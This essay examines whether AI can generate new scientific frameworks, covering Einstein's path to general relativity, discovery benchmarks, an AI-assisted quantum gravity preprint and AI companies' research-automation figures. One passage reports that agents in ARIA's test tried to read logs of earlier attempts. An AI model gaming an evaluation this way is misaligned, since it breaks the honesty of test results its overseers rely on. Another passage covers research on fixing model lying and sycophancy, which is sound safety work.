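All these methods can reward an idea for being different, because a computer can immediately compare it with older ones. But whether an idea matters usually depends on what people later do with it. Five years after Whittle patented his jet engine, he still had no engine and had let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. A machine trained on results after five years would have learned to avoid ideas like his.

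Reward training also needs many rounds of results. In the task where Si and colleagues' model settled on two tricks, each experiment trained a small model for 25 minutes, so 68 rounds needed just over a day of training time. If each result took ten years, 68 rounds would take 680 years.

Developers therefore use substitutes that are available sooner. SciJudge predicts citations correctly about 83 per cent of the time, but it learned from what the scientific community already tends to cite, and a new direction may not yet have a community to cite it. AI laboratories have the same difficulty when they try to give their models research taste.

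Researchers could avoid the wait by training a system only on papers published before, say, 1990, and using the following decades of research to score the directions it proposes. The test by Artiles and colleagues did this with a gap of one year, and a longer gap would give unfamiliar ideas more time to produce results. But this method can only score directions that somebody pursued. If the system proposed an idea that nobody ever tried, somebody would still have to do the research to find out whether it was good.

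## Could AI replace a field's basic assumptions?

A new framework is the hardest of the five kinds of novelty to reward, because it changes what researchers measure and what they count as a good result. People who argue about whether AI could produce one usually cite Albert Einstein, especially general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in 1915. Isaac Newton had treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across empty space. General relativity replaced that force with the curving of space and time by matter, so that falling bodies follow the straightest paths available.

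### "LLMs can't jump"

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, even with everything Einstein knew. Tom Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems. His title refers to a diagram Einstein drew in a letter. In it, a line jumps from experience to a theory's axioms, and deduction then leads from the axioms to consequences that people can check. The argument runs roughly like this:

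1. There are three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact.
2. Language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction.
3. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no anomalous data. A system driven by prediction error had no reason to leave Newton.
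4. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and can't supply them.
5. Einstein reached his key axiom by abduction, from an imagined physical experience.
6. A language model has only text and no physical experience to draw on, so it can't make the same jump.

The misfit in the data was tiny. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this rotation unexplained per century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the theory was wrong about its motion by less than one part in ten million. Astronomers suspected that the pull of an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, caused the discrepancy. This was a sensible guess, because a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846.

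But the misfit was far larger than the uncertainty in the observations, so a program that compared the two would have detected it. The program would have had little reason to propose curved space, though, when an extra planet could explain the misfit with only a few more numbers.

Einstein started from a different fact, which fitted Newton's theory perfectly. A body has an inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body, Newton's theory gives:

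inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × g

Here g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why.

In 1907 Einstein realized that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed lift that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a heavy ball and a light one, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

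This equivalence principle had consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose the lift is 3 metres wide and accelerates as fast as a stone falls on Earth. A beam of light crosses it in a hundred-millionth of a second. In that time the acceleration brings the floor about 5 × 10^−16 metres closer to the beam, less than the width of a proton, so to the physicist the beam curves downwards. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, gravity must bend light too. No experiment in a real lift could have detected this bending, but astronomers measured it in starlight passing near the Sun during an eclipse in 1919.

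### Could a machine have had the same idea?

Zahavy's own account of the history suggests an objection, because Einstein had many existing ideas to build on. Ernst Mach's work had persuaded him that no observer's point of view should be privileged. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism used fields instead of forces acting at a distance, and Einstein wanted to do the same for gravity. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, knew the geometry of curved spaces. The existing theories also contradicted each other. Maxwell's equations give light one fixed speed, but in Newton's physics a traveller who chases a beam of light should see it move more slowly.

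A program can detect a contradiction between theories without anomalous data, and Zahavy agrees that a modern AI might flag this one as it would flag a bug in code. A machine that revised its theories only in response to prediction errors would still have kept Newton's theory, but one that also searched for contradictions would have had a reason to abandon it. Zahavy answers that an AI could find the error without finding the fix.

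Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had almost the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Finding the mistake took two more years. If Zahavy is right, the remaining dispute is about how Einstein arrived at a few physical principles, above all the equivalence principle.

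This step probably didn't require a body. Einstein had to imagine accelerating through empty space in a lift, and a simulator could reproduce the same scene. Even a simulator built only on Newton's laws would show the two balls behaving identically in the lift and in a room on Earth, because the two masses are equal in Newton's physics as well. But the simulation wouldn't show that the match was more than a coincidence.

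Zahavy expects simulation to help. Google DeepMind's Genie generates scenes that an agent can act in, and he thinks future versions could let an AI cut the lift's cable and see what happens. So his argument applies to language models on their own, not to AI in general. He also thinks physical experience is needed only in the physical sciences, and suggests that a jump in mathematics may start from abstract structures. A language model that made a clear jump in mathematics would count against his view that such models are structurally incapable of abduction. The unit distance proof isn't a clear example, because it relied on known number theory.

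Another reply is that jumps are long chains of recombination. Asimov Press notes that Charles Darwin borrowed from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. We could likewise describe general relativity as a combination of fields, curved geometry and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. On this view, a long enough search can produce a new framework without any special faculty. By Gowers's measure, each additional yes-or-no hint a solver needs doubles the length of that search.

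The intermediate steps toward a new theory can look worse than the starting point. The theory that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, and it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. A program that kept only improvements would have gone back to Newton's theory. We can break almost any idea into known parts once we have it, but that doesn't show that a search through those parts would have found it or picked it out from all the wrong combinations.

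### Better predictions with the old concepts

Even if AI can replace a field's basic assumptions, scientists might come to rely on systems that don't. Asimov Press warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI makes ever better predictions within existing concepts while people become less able to ask entirely new kinds of questions.

In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors blamed cholera on foul air. William Farr mapped London's cholera deaths and found that they fell with height above the Thames. He thought bad air was collecting in low places, but low-lying districts were also closer to the contaminated river. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have discovered that a waterborne microbe caused the disease, because nobody had recorded data on microbes in the water.

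Statistics can help challenge a field's basic assumptions if the data include the right variable. John Snow, a London doctor, argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water. He later compared deaths among the customers of two water companies, one of which drew its water from a dirtier stretch of the Thames. He needed only one extra column in the table, showing which company supplied each house. An AI with only the old table couldn't have added that column, but a research agent that could ask for new data might have.

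A second example shows that data sometimes can't decide between frameworks at all. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by timing light along two perpendicular paths, and found no difference. Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move:

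length when moving = length at rest × √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second, so by this formula its diameter of 12,700 kilometres shrinks by about 6 centimetres. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 contains the same formula, but he derived it without needing an ether, from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant speed in a straight line, and all of them measure the same speed of light.

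At first both theories explained the known data about equally well, so a program scored on prediction would not have favored either. Einstein's proved far more fruitful, since it led to E = mc². Asimov Press adds that Henri Poincaré, the leading mathematician of the time, had worked out much of the same mathematics but couldn't bring himself to give up the ether.

A program could choose the simpler theory instead of the more accurate one, but simplicity isn't a reliable guide either. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. His model was simple and matched what physicists knew at the time, but it was wrong.

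### Models that answer but don't doubt

Poincaré's case suggests that a researcher can have all the necessary mathematics and still lack the willingness to doubt. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that language models lack it too. He wrote the essay in 2025 in reply to Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a few years. Wolf had been an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but to his shock he turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned.

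Wolf expects AI to have the same weakness. Developers test their models on hard questions with known answers and train them to be obedient assistants, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that mastering the rules of Go is impressive, but that inventing such a game is the bigger challenge. In science, he said, that would mean asking truly original questions.

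Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. About a year later, an OpenAI model did so when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most experts had believed.

AI models also contradict experts whose work they check. Physicists wrote 50 research problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. Each would take a leading researcher about a day, and the physicists had never published the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Some of its answers looked wrong at first only because the physicists' own answers contained mistakes, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has the model check one of his old papers every day.

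But correcting a calculation is much easier than rejecting an assumption that everyone shares. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) points out that the problems tested whether models could apply known methods, not whether they could make a fundamentally new discovery. So Wolf's complaint about benchmarks still holds, because a test whose setters already know the answers can't show whether a model would ask a question they hadn't thought of.

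### Sending a model back to 1911

One way round this is to test whether a model can make a known discovery that isn't in its training data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity.

A more detailed design is called the Einstein test. Developers submit their system, and a committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough. The committee assembles everything people knew before the breakthrough, and the system may learn only from that collection. The system can request experiments, and a team of helpers gives it the results of any that scientists of the period could have done. It passes if it reaches a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

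To test whether a model can make Einstein's jump, its training text would have to end before 1907, when he published the equivalence principle. By 1911 he had also published a prediction that gravity bends light, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could read both. It would still have to find the right geometry and equations, but Zahavy considers that mostly deduction, which he thinks language models can do.

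A few people have trained language models on old text. Michael Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from text written before 1900. That cut-off suits a test on special relativity, because Maxwell's equations and the Michelson–Morley experiment came before it and Einstein's theory came after. Another model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from text written before 1931. Relativity was well known by then, but researchers could test talkie on nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938.

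If either model failed, we would learn little. Far less text survives from before 1931 than people have written since, and a model trained on less text usually learns less. Both models are also small. Hla's is less than half the size of the smallest model in Tang and Yang's study, and nobody would expect a model that small to do original physics even if it were trained on modern text.

A success would be almost as hard to interpret. One misdated scan, or a modern preface in a reprint of an old book, could expose the model to later ideas. A prompt can also reveal the answer. Asking a model whether a falling man would feel his weight gives it Einstein's idea. Even a short list of relevant experiments is a large hint, because scientists at the time didn't know which experiments would turn out to be relevant.

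In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the shortage of old text by using ordinary language models, which lets them test much stronger ones. They disguise landmark discoveries by rewriting them as puzzles without the usual technical terms, but a model that has read about a discovery may recognise it anyway.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Researchers can also build an artificial world whose laws they know and test whether a model finds them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT did this with planets, to see whether a model that predicts well, as Johannes Kepler's laws did, would also arrive at something like Newton's law of gravity.

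Kepler's laws give the positions of planets but don't apply to falling stones. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be about 1/60², or 1/3,600, of a falling stone's. The Moon's orbit matches this prediction, so the same law covers the Moon and falling stones.

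According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, researchers trained a transformer, the kind of program behind most language models, to predict orbits. Asimov Press reports that it learned from ten million simulated solar systems and became very accurate, but formed no representation of gravity. It had instead learned a collection of statistical regularities that happened to give the right paths.

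The models did better in simpler worlds. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares one of these worlds to a row of lily pads, with a frog that jumps along it and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". A model could work out the row from the calls alone, but its picture of the row got worse as the researchers added positions. In the board game Othello, models predicted the legal moves accurately but were bad at inferring the whole arrangement of pieces.

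This is good evidence for Asimov Press's warning that a system can predict well without the right concepts. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could find a new framework, because the orbit model was trained only to predict, with no reward for finding a simple law. Programs designed to look for simple equations do find them. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. However, people had already chosen the variables, which is often the hard part, as the cholera records show.

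### Discovering invented laws

A research agent has an advantage over the orbit model because it can run experiments and state its hypotheses. The British funding agency ARIA tested this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It invented five virtual worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had three to six instruments and about five laws that were completely unlike those on Earth.

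The agency built an agent called Albert, which had up to 24 hours to find the laws of each world. After initial exploration, one part of Albert proposed several hypotheses and ways to test them. Another part chose the most useful one, and a third carried out the experiment. They repeated this cycle until Albert submitted a theory or ran out of time.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world and four of the five in the world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all five laws of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. It found no more than three of the five laws in any of the other three worlds with either model, so its total with GPT-5.5 was at most about 18 of 25. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

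ARIA scored the models rather generously, counting only the best of three attempts in each world and not penalising wrong laws. If a model found a world's only law in half its attempts, the best of three would include it 88 per cent of the time. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another.

The result still counts against the claim that language models can only repeat rules they have seen. Their knowledge of real physics didn't help in these worlds, so they had to work out the laws from experiments. But Albert's task was to look for hidden laws, and ARIA had given it instruments that could reveal them, whereas Farr didn't know that anything was missing from his records.

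Another experiment tested a distinction central to Zahavy's argument, between finding an error and finding the fix. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) altered some of the rules of formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a simple notation for describing computations. They asked language models whether the rules had changed and how. The models often noticed that something was different but struggled to say which rules had changed. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. In preliminary results, more time to reason seemed to help only slightly.

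Zahavy would expect this pattern. But a model that identifies some of the hidden changes is capable of abduction, even if it is unreliable. The experiment also doesn't test how a model would do when the right answer requires a concept nobody has yet defined.

### A quantum theory of gravity

Quantum gravity would be a test with no known answer. In September 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a language model would count as artificial general intelligence if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

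Physicists today are in a similar position to Einstein's in 1907. General relativity and quantum mechanics both make excellent predictions, but they conflict, and no experiment has shown how to reconcile them.

In a November 2026 preprint, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran claimed to replace the basic assumptions about gravity in empty space. He is the only author, lists Stanford University as his affiliation and also works at OpenAI. He says he spent months on the work with GPT-6 Astra, which helped with some of the calculations and proofs and processed about 400 million tokens (fragments of text), according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

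Physicists often start with a fixed space and time, add small ripples and treat the ripples as particles called gravitons. But precise calculations then give infinities that the usual methods can't remove. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) doesn't assume a fixed space and time. He considers a region called a causal diamond, which light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event.

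He first solves the classical equations that restrict the gravitational field on the diamond's boundary, leaving only the quantities that can vary freely. He then replaces the classical relations between those quantities with quantum ones. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together and sums over all possible states of the boundaries they share.

Chandrasekaran reports that each of these sums is finite. One of them describes how a pair of gravitons appears and disappears. It has a finite value at the actual strength of gravity, G, even though the usual method of expanding in powers of G gives an infinity. A much simpler integral behaves in the same way:

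∫₀^∞ dk ÷ [(1 + k)(1 + Gk)] = ln(1/G) ÷ (1 − G)

If G is 0.01, the answer is about 4.7. But expanding in powers of G before integrating gives 1 ÷ (1 + k) as the first term, and its integral is infinite. So an infinity can come from the method of approximation even when the quantity is finite.

The preprint also derives the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, and recovers Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections at low energies. These results are useful checks, but physicists already knew both, and other approaches to quantum gravity also reproduce the entropy formula.

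The objections are serious. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), one critic argues that finite results don't amount to a full quantum theory of gravity. In general relativity, the laws can't depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says the preprint takes this requirement as an axiom and doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms. It also hasn't shown that its method leads to only one set of quantum laws.

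Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* reports further limits stated in the preprint. The work covers only gravity without matter, offers nothing measurable today, and relies at one important point on a step that a footnote calls heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports more reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thinks the preprint solves none of the serious problems, and says Claude found more than ten faults in it. He works on a rival theory, so he isn't neutral, but other physicists can check his objections. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist, says the preprint contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with many existing ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri is more positive about the amount of work in it,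 which he thinks would have taken years without AI.

No proof checker can settle this dispute the way Lean settled the one over the Riemann hypothesis. Other physicists will have to examine the mathematics, and even a consistent theory might not describe our universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published five days before the preprint, argues that physicists already have sophisticated candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose among them.

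Even if Chandrasekaran's theory were correct, it might not show that AI can make the jump Zahavy describes. In October, Chandrasekaran described using AI agents on an earlier problem about black holes. He chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged which answers mattered, while the agents calculated, explored alternatives and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same way on quantum gravity, he supplied the axioms himself.

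Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, discussed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. He thinks the proof shows that language models can carry out long, difficult arguments once somebody has stated the goal. He distinguishes this from choosing the right physical principles, which he thinks quantum gravity still needs.

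## Is the field of AI itself short of new ideas?

We can follow this dispute as it happens in AI research, because an experiment can take half an hour instead of a decade and public benchmarks record the results. If people are running out of ideas for improving AI, those results should show it. Several companies are also trying to automate the research with their own models, and their figures should give some sign of whether AI can supply new ideas if people run out.

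### Where the progress came from

Language models have improved partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers have found algorithms that use it more efficiently. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

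A gain that large could come from many ideas or a few. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Their designs ranged from the oldest, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), to the newest, a modern version of the transformer. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can access every earlier word directly.

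Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach the same performance. Most of the individual changes cut computing by less than half, and their separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of them evidently overlap. Even after adding innovations from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

They found much of the rest by training larger models. At a more demanding level of performance, the gap between the two designs grew from 7.9 to 29. The transformer's advantage depends on how much computing a developer uses, roughly like this:

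efficiency gain = k × C^s

Here C is the computing power, k is a constant, and s measures how quickly the gain grows. If s is 0, the idea gives the same gain at any amount of computing power, which seems to be true of most of the smaller changes. If s is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the gain four times as large, even without another new idea. Similarly, the advantage of jet engines over propellers grows with speed.

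Extrapolating to 2023 computing power, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 11.7 doublings. The switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied 8.5 of the doublings. Another 1.9 came from a better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any increase in computing into larger models, but in 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that the text should grow as fast as the models. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues examined supplied 1.4 doublings.

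Two ideas, a new method and the correction of a mistake, account for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could explain. The calculation is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million adjustable values and leading models in 2023 had thousands of times as many. It also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain differ partly because researchers measure it at different scales. Parker Whitfill has argued that Ho and colleagues' figure may be about ten times too high, because the models with better algorithms also tended to use more computing power. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

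| Estimate | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| The same, reduced tenfold | 2,200-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 computing levels | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 100-fold | under 1.5-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues assumed a threefold gain per year in their model of self-sustaining acceleration. Over eleven years, that would come to about 177,000-fold.

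Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Compared with an LSTM, the transformer seems to improve every year, because its advantage grows as developers use more computing. That part of the progress disappears if the starting point is an early transformer. If s is 0.2 and computing grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, an old idea gains roughly 30 per cent a year in measured efficiency with no further research.

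This weakens the case for a feedback loop. If much of the past progress came from bigger computers rather than more research, adding AI researchers without adding computing power would produce less progress than the historical record suggests.

### An age of research

Some prominent researchers think the field has already got most of what it can from its few big ideas. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. He said the field had to return to an age of research, and that there were now more AI companies than ideas. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models of any size are not a path to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, rather than how people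 write about it. Both men run companies pursuing other approaches, so they have an interest in this argument, as OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one.

Benchmarks don't show that the field has stalled. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch's Capabilities Index has also risen faster since about April 2024.

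Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained with checkable rewards. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, a few months after the index began to rise faster, but a few dozen models are too few to date that change very precisely.

This looks like a new S-curve that began as an older one flattened. Starting it took an idea, so Sutskever was right that scaling the old method wasn't enough. But the idea was less radical than the transformer. AlphaGo had learned from wins and losses years earlier, and researchers applied the same principle to language models. Sutskever knew about reasoning models when he gave his interview, and thought they still generalised much worse than people do.

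The new curve may also flatten sooner than the old one. Suppose a company raises the share of its computing used for reasoning training from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. It has increased reasoning training fiftyfold without buying more chips, but it can't do so again. After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the company's total computing.

### Is a third curve beginning?

More recent data suggest another acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, that the pace has nearly doubled since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7, and the pace without it would be about 1.2.

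METR cautions that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to long tasks than Epoch's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics.

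Checkable rewards train models on the kind of task that the index measures. A model's score on the index could therefore rise quickly even if Sutskever's complaint about generalisation remained true. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

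Anthropic recently told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But a company could double its pace entirely by refining methods it already has, so crossing the threshold wouldn't show that AI had found a new research direction.

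People found the transformer, the case for scaling and reasoning training. The remaining question is whether AI can find what comes after them.

### Faster code, same goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

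Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up by the same factor. In METR's contest, for example, agents started from code that experts had already polished, and the best agent gained about 1.5 per cent.

Both tests measure optimisation, because people chose the goal and the scoring method in advance. They show how quickly a model can improve a score, but neither would give it credit for asking whether the small system was worth training.

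In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

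The details are also self-reported. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction. The small share of planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision takes few words even when a year of work depends on it.

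Anthropic published a similar measure the same month. Its index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while AI does most of the work.

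By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this work as driven by Claude, which is easy to misread because a person still writes the prompt that starts a level 4 task. AI would find the problem for itself only at level 5, and Mint reports that Anthropic hasn't reached that level in any work it measured.

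### Why the companies' figures are hard to use

Staff surveys give much higher numbers than company-wide measures. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions, and the assumption that people can judge their own productivity.

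Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole would speed up much less, because faster coding doesn't make a training run finish sooner. People also have to keep up with the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions used for setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

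Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions in METR's report by saying the details could help others go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That fits the companies' definitions, which leave the choice of direction to people.

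### Does it matter who has the big ideas?

Anthropic considers the objection that the work people still do matters most, and answers that "eureka" moments rarely advance AI. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI takes over that cycle, progress could accelerate even if models never learn to choose good research directions.

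Gundlach and colleagues' results make this answer less reassuring. Ideas like the transformer were rare, but they account for most of the efficiency gain that researchers have traced.

Anthropic still has a point, because part of the transformer's benefit came only with more computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the computing levels of 2017, and about 350 times as efficient at those of 2023. To get the larger gain, people had to build bigger data centres, fix failed training runs and collect more text. AI could speed up all of this work, though long-run growth would still depend on how often new methods appear.

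Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress stalls because more computing and data can't produce judgement, and going further would need something like a replacement for the transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has stopped improving yet. But an S-curve is steep before it flattens, so we can't tell from today's rapid progress how soon it will level off.

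### Twenty-eight researchers against a search

Two experiments from 2026 came close to directly testing AI systems as researchers. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but they got opposite results.

The more encouraging paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes agents that try to correct bad behaviour in other language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic. For each of ten such faults, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, got a score and tried again.

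Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score that a method closed. They then combined these shares:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n)^(1/n)

Here c₁ is the share of the gap closed on the first benchmark, and so on. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on the third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest part of the problem.

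For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The agents had more chances than the people did, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and never saw a result. On three of the seven faults, none of their ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, and a second try might have fixed some of those ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the people had about four ideas per fault. If both sets of scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about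 1 for the best of four.

Some of the improvement was real, because the agents' top methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. Being able to try 150 methods is also an advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most about $960, plus the computing for training. One human idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with runs where agents chose their own approach. The human ideas brought no improvement, so the agents may not need experienced researchers to tell them where to begin. But people had already made the larger choices by deciding which faults mattered and building benchmarks that could measure them. Within those limits, the variety of the agents' methods stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, as their scores rose.

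### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research that gave it no score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

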